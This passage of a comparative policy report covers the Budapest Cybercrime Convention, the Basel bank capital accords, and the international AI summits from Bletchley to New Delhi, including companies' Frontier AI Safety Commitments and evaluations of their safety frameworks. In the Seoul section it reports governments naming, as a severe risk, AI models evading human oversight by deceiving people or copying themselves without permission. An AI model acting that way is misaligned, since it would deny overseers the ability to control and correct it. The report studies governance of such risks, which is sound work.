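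The Convention also requires countries to let their police order a person or company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days and to hand data over. Police must also be able to search computers and seize what they find, record traffic data (who contacted whom, when and by what route) in real time, and intercept the content of messages in serious cases. These powers cover any crime that leaves electronic evidence. Betty Shave, another of the American negotiators, remembers a foreign murder case from this period in which the suspect had researched the method online and the search records were on servers in the United States.

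To make the powers useful across borders, every party must have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. If one party asks another to preserve data, the second must normally do so even if the act under investigation is not a crime there. It must keep the data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request for access.

If the United States and the Philippines had both been parties with the required laws in May 2000, releasing the Love Bug would have been a crime in both countries, because the worm damaged files and jammed mail servers. American investigators could have called the Manila contact point on the first night and asked it to have the internet provider's records preserved, then sent a formal request for them. De Guzman could have faced extradition if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both countries. If the Philippines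 had refused to hand over its own citizen, it would have had to put the case before its own prosecutors.

Most of this is precise enough that an inspector can read a country's criminal code and see whether an offence is missing. Other parts are harder to check because each country decides how to meet them. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and limits on police powers must adequately protect human rights. A committee of the parties assesses how well countries apply the convention and publishes guidance on it. An international court can rule on a breach only if the countries concerned agree to go to one.

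### How the treaty became a template

The Convention had 82 parties by 6 May 2026, and two more states had signed but not ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The parties include the United States, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. A country outside the Council of Europe can join if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

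The convention's influence extends beyond its members because any government can copy its text. The articles are written in the form a legislator needs, with each offence defined and the optional elements marked. The Council of Europe encourages countries to use them as a checklist or model law, and since 2014 its programme office in Romania has trained officials and advised governments on drafting. The table, from the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), shows how many of the UN's 193 member states fall into each group.

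| | Jan 2013 | Jan 2018 | Feb 2020 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences "largely in place" | 70 | 93 | 106 | 134 |
| Police powers "largely in place" | 50 | 74 | 82 | 104 |
| Party, signatory or invited to join | 57 | 71 | 74 | 97 |
| Used the Convention as a guideline or source | 124 | 142 | 153 | 164 |

"Largely in place" means that a country has specific provisions corresponding to most of the Convention's articles on the subject. Those provisions may not fully match the Convention, and they may go unenforced. According to the report, some governments have adopted laws without the regulations needed to apply them, and others have left drafts pending for years.

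### Did the treaty cause the laws?

The figures do not establish that the Council of Europe's programme office caused the rise from 70 to 134, although another Council report presents the rise as the office's "direct legislative impact". Countries had their own reasons to outlaw hacking and online fraud as more of their citizens went online, and a country that did so independently could still count as having the offences in place. There is also almost no comparison group, since 186 of the 193 states have taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities.

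Membership alone cannot explain the spread. Even if all 97 states with a formal link to the Convention had the offences in their law, at least 37 others had them too. National law can also come before membership. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, a country that wants to join usually starts by showing that it has a law or draft law that fits the Convention, although the wish to join may be the reason for passing that law.

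The evidence for influence is better in Africa. The number of African states with most of the offences in their law rose from 6 in 2013 to 34 in 2025, accounting for 28 of the 64 states added worldwide. Over the same period, the number that had taken part in the Council's activities rose from 20 to 53, while only 15 more acquired a formal link to the Convention. We would expect this pattern if training and a ready-made text mattered more than ratification, but mobile phones and online banking also spread across much of the continent in those years.

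The Love Bug prompted the Philippines to pass its first law against viruses in June 2000, before there was a treaty to copy. The country's fuller law of 2012 uses the Convention's names for the main offences, in nearly the same order, and it joined the Convention in 2018. The Convention probably had more effect on what countries wrote into their laws than on whether they legislated at all. That effect still matters, because investigators in two countries can cooperate more easily if both laws describe the same crime.

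A government that copies a treaty into domestic law can still add to it. The Philippine law of 2012 also increased the penalty for libel committed online, which the Convention does not require, and in 2020 a Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa under that provision.

### Who wrote it, and who refused it

The most common complaint about the Convention is that a few rich countries wrote it for everyone else. Of the 45 countries that took part in the talks, 41 belonged to the Council of Europe and the others were Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. A drafting group from ten countries with a Dutch chair did much of the detailed work. No Latin American country took part, and South Africa, the only African participant, had not ratified the Convention by the end of 2025.

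Donald Piragoff, the Canadian negotiator, rejects the description of the treaty as merely European and points to nearly twenty years of earlier work in the OECD, the UN and elsewhere. The small group also had advantages. It dropped subjects its members could not agree on, such as encryption and police searches of computers in other countries without consent. Some European countries wanted to ban hate speech, but the American constitution would have kept the United States, where much of the world's data was held, from joining. The negotiators moved hate speech into an optional protocol, which followed in 2003. The US Senate approved the Convention in 2006.

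Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time and helped prepare the Convention, but never signed it. Its stated objection is to Article 32, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, provided that a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. For example, French police could copy messages from a French fraud victim's account on a server in another party's territory with only the victim's consent. Alexander Seger, former head of the secretariat of the Convention's committee, writes in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, that G8 ministers had accepted the same provision in Moscow in October 1999. He thinks Russia actually refused because it wanted state control of information and had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. Seger is a partisan in this dispute, but the Moscow meeting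 makes Russia's stated objection harder to accept.

China has not joined either, and has pressed for rules under the UN. Seger calls Russia the largest single source of cybercrime, so the Convention does badly at including the main producers, although the country with the most evidence did join. The Convention also has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, so a state that tolerates hackers as long as they attack only foreigners faces no penalty under the treaty for staying out.

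An international coalition of civil liberties groups had different objections, telling the Council of Europe in 2000 that the draft went against established protections for the individual. Shave recalls complaints that it would harm defendants' rights and turn security researchers into criminals by banning hacking tools. The negotiators reworded the article on hacking tools, which now excludes the authorised testing of computers, and Shave considers many of the other complaints misinformed. The safeguards are still a weakness. Every party must give its police the same strong powers, but the limits on those powers depend largely on domestic law and courts, which are much weaker in some countries than in others.

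### Two decades to an update

A common frustration for police under the Convention is that they may need help from the United States to investigate an email fraud committed within their own country, because the provider keeps the data there. The Second Additional Protocol addresses this, partly by letting investigators ask companies in other countries directly for information that identifies a subscriber. It opened for signature in May 2022, more than twenty years after the Convention. Fifty-two states had signed it by the end of 2025, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force, and Costa Rica's in the spring of 2026 was only the fourth, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026).

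Pedro Verdelho, a Portuguese prosecutor who took part in both negotiations, explains why the second was harder. In the 1990s the experts were working on something new and agreed quickly on most points. More states took part in the protocol negotiations, and the proposals touched on human rights and basic principles of their domestic law, which made the talks "painful" at times. His account is some of the best evidence in any of these cases for agreeing early, because he negotiated on the same subject before and after national laws had matured. But the protocol also required more of states, so its content may have contributed as much to the delay as its timing.

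The Convention's original text has aged better than its slow updating suggests. It defines offences by what a person does, without naming particular technologies, so the committee could issue guidance in 2022 on applying it to ransomware. The article on child sexual abuse material covers realistic images as well as photographs of real children, so the 2001 wording can cover AI-generated images, although parties may opt out of the clause on realistic images. Lock-in has been a bigger problem for the rules on cooperation, which depend on where companies store their data.

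### The rival convention

Russia wanted a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start work on one, although the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that more states voted against or abstained than voted in favour. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

Russia's drafts included offences such as "extremism", but most of its proposals failed, and the new treaty's provisions on offences, police powers and cooperation largely copy the Budapest text. Seger and the Russian government disagree on most other points, but both say this, and the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh describes the main Budapest norms as "reproduced or improved". By 2022, when the talks began, well over a hundred countries had drawn on the Budapest Convention for their own laws, so its wording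 was an obvious starting point. The dispute over cybercrime produced a second treaty with much the same core as the first, unlike the dispute over GM crops, which ended in conflicting rules.

The UN treaty is wider in a way that worries human rights groups. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and some governments punish dissent that severely. It also contains safeguards, which Iran tried to remove with Russian support, and a country may refuse requests that amount to political persecution. How well these will work is unknown, because the treaty is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members, but only three had ratified, of the 40 needed for it to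 take effect. The United States had not signed. In August, Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reported that Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of the year and to ratify it with reservations.

Competition from the UN talks on a new cybercrime treaty seems to have helped the Budapest Convention. The number of states that had joined, signed or been invited to join rose from 74 in early 2020 to 97 at the end of 2025, with an unusually large increase after the talks began in 2022.

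As part of the 2024 compromise, the Assembly agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add offences to the UN treaty, and states will meet in January 2027 to consider it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. Russia's list includes extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computers. Anjum and Abdalla object that governments are proposing to extend a treaty that nobody has tried to apply. They add that using AI does not by itself make an act a new kind of crime, since the existing text is neutral about technology. The EU, Norway and New Zealand also want evidence of a gap before adding offences. Britain proposes to ask first whether the convention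 is insufficient, which will be hard to judge while 37 more countries still have to ratify it.

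## The Basel capital accord

The Budapest Convention asked governments to pass laws that most of them lacked. In the 1980s, by contrast, the main banking countries already had rules on bank capital, but the rules differed. In July 1988 supervisors from twelve countries agreed on one minimum standard, now called Basel I after the Swiss city where they met. More than 100 countries have adopted it, and the supervisors have spent most of the time since then correcting it.

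### What capital does

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, mostly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. For example, a bank with 100 in loans might have 92 in deposits and 8 in capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the capital falls to 3 and depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay 10, the bank cannot pay its depositors in full, and other banks that have lent to it may be in trouble too.

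Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, because shareholders bear losses first and expect a higher return. If shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 5%, funding a loan of 100 with 6 of capital costs the bank 5.6 a year, and funding it with 3 of capital costs 5.3. That gap matters when banks compete to lend to large companies at thin margins. A regulator that demands more capital than its neighbours therefore makes its banks safer but less competitive, which gives every country a reason to keep its requirements low.

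### From a bank failure to a common standard

On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York, where business had only just begun. New York's interbank market, in which banks lend to one another, came to a standstill, according to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* by Citéco, a Paris museum of economics. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) industrialised countries founded what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided the supervision of banks' foreign branches between home and host countries but did not cover capital.

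Each country went on setting its own capital rules. By 1985 American regulators required capital of 6% of total assets, whatever the assets were. The Bank of England weighted assets by risk and privately set a ratio for each bank, and West Germany limited a bank's loans to 18 times its capital. Japanese supervisors accepted much lower capital ratios, partly because Japanese banks owned shares worth far more than their books showed. Countries also disagreed about what counted as capital. British banks' reported capital had jumped to 7.4% of assets in 1969, mostly because they disclosed reserves they had previously hidden. Most of the leading countries were thus at the enforced stage, but their rules were hard to compare.

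The push for a common rule came from the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, when governments that owed the largest American banks more than those banks' entire capital could not pay. The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors. Congress agreed, but demanded in return that American banks hold more capital. The banks protested that this would put them further behind their Japanese rivals. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 directed regulators to set minimum capital levels, and directed the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* goes further, saying that Congress made higher American requirements depend on an international agreement.

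In January 1987 the Fed and the Bank of England announced a joint standard. According to Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, they agreed on a common definition of capital and a system of risk weights. They also counted off-balance-sheet promises, such as guarantees, for which a bank has not yet paid out money. American regulators adopted risk weighting, which Britain already used. Negotiations with the rest of the G10 began at once, and the Basel Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988.

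### The arithmetic of 8%

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects the type of borrower, adds up the results and takes 8% of the total. The weights are 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, though the 10% weight applies only where a national supervisor chooses it.

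| Loan of 100 to | Weight | Weighted amount | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| A household, secured on its home | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| A company | 100% | 100 | 8 |

A bank that made all four loans would have lent 400, but its weighted assets would be 170 and it would need 13.6 of capital. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest could include some kinds of long-term debt and other items that national supervisors chose to accept.

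The accord was far more precise than most early agreements, and an examiner with a bank's accounts could check most of it in an afternoon. But it was soft law. Parajon Skinner (2023), an American law professor, told a congressional committee that Basel standards are only informal recommendations in US law, and that regulators can apply them only under powers that Congress has given them. American bank regulators already had such powers, and four agencies wrote the accord into their rules in 1989, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. By September 1993, the Committee reported that the G10's international banks were meeting the minimum. Existing domestic law had quickly given the accord legal force, as ratification does for a treaty.

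### How banks worked around the weights

The accord gave every company the same risk weight, however likely it was to repay. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to a sound company or a shaky one. After funding costs, it earns 0.5 a year from the sound company and 3 from the shaky one. If it expects to lose 0.1 a year on the sound loan and 2 on the shaky one, its expected profits are 0.4 and 1. Both loans require 8 of capital, so the sound loan returns 5% on capital and the shaky one 12.5%. The accord's designers wanted to make banks safer, but within the 100% category they gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers.

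Banks also moved sound loans off their books through securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to an outside company that pays for them by issuing debt to investors. The bank often promised to lend to that company if investors stopped buying the debt. Under the accord, a promise to lend for a year or less needed no capital, so banks made promises that lasted 364 days. A loan that had needed capital equal to 8% of its value now needed none, although the bank would be exposed again if investors stopped buying. That happened in 2007, and banks had to take back large amounts of mortgage debt.

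The weights for foreign borrowers were cruder still. A bank needed no capital for a dollar loan to Turkey's government, because Turkey belonged to the OECD, but it needed capital equal to 8% of the same loan to Singapore's government. For a loan to a Thai bank, it needed 1.6% if the loan was due within a year and 8% if it ran longer. This favoured the kind of short loans that foreign banks refused to renew when the Asian crisis began in 1997. Lenders prefer to keep loans to risky borrowers short anyway, so the accord probably added to this pattern without creating it.

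### Thirty years of repairs

The Committee responded to these faults with amendments from 1991 onwards and a proposal for a replacement in June 1999, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Committee. The replacement, Basel II, followed in June 2004, sixteen years after the original. It tied a company's weight to its credit rating, so that for a loan of 100 a bank needed 1.6 of capital if the company had the best rating, 12 if it had the worst, and still 8 if it was unrated. It also let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Lall (2014) describes intense battles over the rules between these large international banks and the rest of the industry.

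The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began before American banks had started to use Basel II in earnest. The Committee tightened its rules on securitisation in July 2009 and agreed on Basel III in December 2010. Basel III raised the minimum for ordinary shareholders' money from 2% to 4.5% of weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which requires core capital of at least 3% of all assets, whatever their weights. The bank in the table would need 12 of core capital under this ratio, compared with 6.8 under the 1988 rule.

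In December 2017 the Committee finished the package by limiting how far banks' own models can lower their weighted assets, which can no longer fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's model gives 50 where the standard weights give 100, the bank must use 72.5, and its minimum capital, at 8%, rises from 4 to 5.8.

This is slow compared with the ozone treaties' adjustment procedure, which bound every party within months. The delay also looks like lock-in, although the accord set only a minimum. Any country could have required its own banks to hold more capital against loans to risky companies in 1989. Countries probably held back because their banks would have lost business to foreign rivals, so competition did more than the accord's text to keep the faulty weights in place.

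The United States still has not adopted the last part. Regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, and the banks fought it. In March 2026 three agencies withdrew it and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would cut requirements by about 5%, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026). It had no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, Reuters, 2026).

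Europe has gone further but has not finished either. The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, but that year it postponed the rules on trading risk until January 2027. The Bank of England also moved its start date to January 2027, saying it wanted to know what the Americans would do. The Committee's deadline, which it had extended because of the pandemic, was January 2023.

Members commit in the Committee's charter to apply its standards in full, and since 2012 they have reviewed one another's rules. BIS says that many jurisdictions improved their rules during these reviews. But a poor rating carries no penalty, and in 2014 reviewers rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" without forcing a change. *Basel Endgame*, by Cecchetti and co-authors, argues that the American debate wrongly combined two questions, whether to follow the international standard and whether to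 raise capital requirements. They would like the United States to do both, but it could adopt the standard without raising total requirements, which would preserve cooperation and leave the debate over higher capital for later.

### Shared worry or American pressure?

Kapstein, a political scientist who wrote about the accord in 1989, emphasises what the central bankers had in common. The debt crisis and several large bank failures had frightened them, but none could raise capital requirements much at home without handicapping their own country's banks, so an agreement let them all do what each already wanted. Kapstein also gives weight to American and British market power. Simmons cites that account for the claim that Japan, Germany and France accepted the joint standard partly because their banks might otherwise fail to meet the rules in New York and London.

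Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the accord did not benefit everyone. In their account, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about the banks without hurting the banks, so they tried to impose the same cost on Japanese competitors. Japan agreed only after the United States had used its financial market to remove the option of leaving things as they were. If this is right, the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones, and Japan would have preferred no agreement.

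The text partly supports them, since it lists competitive inequality as one of the two problems the accord was meant to solve. But Japan won a large concession that let supervisors count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares a bank held as supplementary capital. A Japanese bank that had bought shares for 100 and saw them rise to 300 could add 90 to its capital without raising any money. With Tokyo share prices near their peak, that made the 8% standard much easier to meet. If Washington aimed to hobble Japanese banks, it accepted a weak rule that hurt them only when the Japanese market crashed in 1990.

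A third account, from Simmons, explains the accord's spread better than the other two. Banks cannot easily tell how safe a foreign bank is to lend to, so they take compliance with a recognised capital rule as a sign of safety. Once New York and London had adopted the 8% standard, other countries had reason to copy it because their own banks would otherwise look second-rate. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that the pressure to follow was "considerable". Many developing countries adopted a rule they had no part in writing. Simmons does not call this cooperation, because a dominant financial centre had changed everyone else's options.

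Despite their different labels, these accounts all give a large role to two countries whose markets foreign banks could not give up. Losing access to those markets is the kind of penalty for laxity that the prisoner's dilemma in the first section requires. The accord is therefore good evidence for Ball's hope that others will adopt tested American practice, but that hope depends on how much foreign firms need the American market and on whether Washington wants others to follow, as Congress ensured it did in 1983.

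### Starting small and widening later

The Committee has grown from twelve countries to 28 jurisdictions. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why starting with a few members and adding others later can produce stricter agreements than inviting everybody at once. It suggests that founders admit new members in order of how much cooperation each wants, beginning with the keenest.

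In a simplified version, five states prefer rules of strictness 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. They start at 0 because they have no rule yet, and all participants must agree to each increase. If all five negotiate together, they stop at 5, because the least willing state refuses to go further. If the three that prefer the strictest rules begin alone, they stop at 8, and the other two must choose between joining at 8 and staying at 0. Both join, because their preferred levels are closer to 8 than to 0, so all five end up at 8. A sixth state that preferred 3 would stay out, because 3 is closer to 0.

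This works only if newcomers cannot loosen the rule after joining and staying out has real disadvantages, since a state that enjoys the benefits from outside has no reason to join. Downs and colleagues tested their argument on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. Gilligan (2004) objects that the trade-off between many members and strict rules arises from the theory's assumption that every member follows the same rule. Treaties can avoid it by setting different obligations for different members, as the ozone treaties did by giving developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

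Basel fits the model best in January 1987, when two governments settled a standard before Japan, whose banks had more to lose, had any say in it, and less well after that. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of the world trade system, examines the risk that a body which decides by consensus achieves less as it grows. The lapse of the WTO's moratorium on digital duties is a good example. But the Basel Committee roughly doubled its membership in 2009 and agreed on Basel III the next year. Growth does not explain the delay in adopting the final package, because the late members include the United States and Britain, which wrote the first draft of the original accord.

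### Why securities regulators failed in 1992

Securities regulators tried and failed to agree on capital rules in the same years. Their international body, IOSCO, began work in 1987 on common standards for firms that trade shares and bonds. Its 1989 framework was so general that American, British and Japanese rules already fitted it. *Challenges to Harmonizing International Capital Standards Remain* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the framework had not required the United States to change anything.

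Regulators disagreed over the details. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let firms count shares from only 12 foreign exchanges towards their capital, while Britain recognised 80. American rules also required firms to hold capital against positions that other countries treated as safely offset by other trades. Banks that traded securities feared they would have to hold more capital than securities firms did. No international body could impose a standard, so everyone had to agree. Later in 1992 the talks between IOSCO and the Basel Committee collapsed when the SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, rejected a proposal that would have let firms hold much less capital against shares than American law required.

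The SEC had imposed minimum financial requirements on all securities firms after a crisis in the late 1960s, so immature domestic rules were not the obstacle. American bank supervisors and the SEC wanted different things. Congress had ordered bank supervisors to win other countries' cooperation, and a failing foreign bank could damage American ones. GAO found that the SEC had usually changed its rules to protect customers at home. A securities firm in trouble can also sell most of its holdings quickly, so its failure seemed less likely to spread than a bank's. The SEC had little to gain from a common standard and would have had to weaken its own rules to get one. The United States and Britain, whose agreement had started the bank accord, were on opposite sides this time.

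In 1996 the Basel Committee went ahead without the securities regulators and issued capital rules for banks' trading. The SEC kept its stricter approach until 2004, when it let the largest American securities firms calculate their capital with their own models, much as Basel II did for banks. Lehman Brothers used this option, although economists dispute how much the change added to its borrowing. Its collapse in September 2008 turned banks' existing troubles into a worldwide crisis.

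## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Basel accord had no legal force of its own, but the supervisors who wrote it could already order their banks to follow it. Hardly any government had that kind of power over AI developers in November 2023, when the first international summit on frontier AI met at Bletchley Park in England. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that made developers report very large training runs. Congress had passed nothing on the subject, however, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China had binding rules for chatbots offered to the public, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and Britain relied on promises from companies.

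Governments have met three more times, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Their declarations became more specific in Seoul and much weaker afterwards. Companies' promises in Seoul lasted better, and several legislatures have since written parts of them into law.

### Four declarations

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In their strongest commitment, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research, and keep up a global dialogue. They also set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" at home, which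 could differ with national circumstances. The signatories therefore expected separate national rules from the start. They promised to act on the risks only "as appropriate", so no one could have verified whether a signatory had broken that promise.

The Seoul summit produced three texts, none of which China signed. On 21 May, the day the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three.

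The ministers went furthest, naming two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this plan more strongly, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but no shared thresholds followed.

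The subject changed in Paris, where *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) covered only civil uses of AI. Its priorities include wider access to AI, effects on work and energy use. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. They noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not add to them. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry.

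The United States came back for New Delhi, where it endorsed the same text as China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* sets out the seven themes, which range from computing access to worker training. Under most of them, governments "take note of" or "recognize" some charter, playbook or platform and usually label it voluntary. The UN General Assembly has defined "takes note" as implying neither approval nor disapproval. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the seven themes.

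The New Delhi declaration seems to keep one sentence from Bletchley in altered form. In 2023, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". This softer wording was settled before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, already had the final wording of all seven themes, with a blank for the number of countries.

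| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | about 60 | 89 |
| United States | signed | signed | did not sign | endorsed |
| China | signed | did not sign | signed | endorsed |
| Strongest words on severe risk | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | "plan to collaborate" on thresholds | "note" earlier voluntary commitments | "recognize the importance of security" |

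News reports give the New Delhi declaration 86, 88, 89 or 91 endorsers, depending on the date and whether they count international organisations. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by 21 February, 88 in total. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and on 24 February IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91, made up of 89 countries and the two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which presumably leaves out the other organisation.

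National rules were maturing while the declarations got weaker. By February 2026 the EU had passed the AI Act, and California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI. If mature domestic law led governments to write more precise agreements, the New Delhi summit should have produced the most precise text of the four. But a new American administration had turned against regulation, and the group had tripled in size. In the model by Downs and colleagues, a large group that needs everyone's consent goes no further than its least willing member. Most of the new members have no frontier developer of their own and care more about access to AI than about controlling it, so for them the New Delhi text may have been an improvement.

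### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, gives the text and lists the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, nine months later.

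1. The company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them. It takes advice from its home government as appropriate, explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples of situations that would cross them.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for model weights it has not released.
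4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard is enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, to report publicly on how they carry it out, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. They could change their approach if they announced the changes and gave their reasons.

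The text was much more precise than anything governments had signed. Anyone could check on 10 February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. The text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, which is close to the inspector's test that earlier sections applied to treaties. The promise to stop development in the extreme case is stronger than most AI laws, but its strength depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself.

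### Who published a framework

Many companies missed the deadline or met it badly. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that month that most of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Ten were original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI), and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later.

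METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests what AI models can do, names six signatories with no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks separately, and Samsung has published a framework only for AI that runs on devices such as phones. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's best-known models, never signed. The leading American developers signed and published frameworks, so coverage of the main producers is good in the United States but close to nil in China.

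A company can rewrite its published framework faster than any treaty could change. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more from February 2026 onwards. But frequent revision also makes it hard for outsiders to know which promise the company is keeping.

The most important case of restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small set of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, finds this consistent with the Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks are unacceptable. It also points out that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have chosen differently for commercial reasons. A single case cannot show whether Anthropic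 acted because of the promise or on its own judgement.

### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed study of the twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each one against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgements. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

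The study looks for a measurable sign of danger paired with a measurable standard for the safeguards. Suppose a company fears that its model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. It could promise "appropriate" safeguards if the model gives "significant" help. It could instead promise a trial in which half the volunteers use the model and half use only the internet. If those with the model complete twice as many laboratory steps, the company will not release it until its filters stop 99% of test requests for such help. An outsider with the data could check the second promise, but nobody could check the first.

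Most companies used wording closer to "significant". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For major decisions such as pausing development, they often used phrases like "may consider". Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

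Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scores 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 50%, their averages are 37.5% and 25%, but a company that matched the better practice on each criterion would score 62.5%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
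|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
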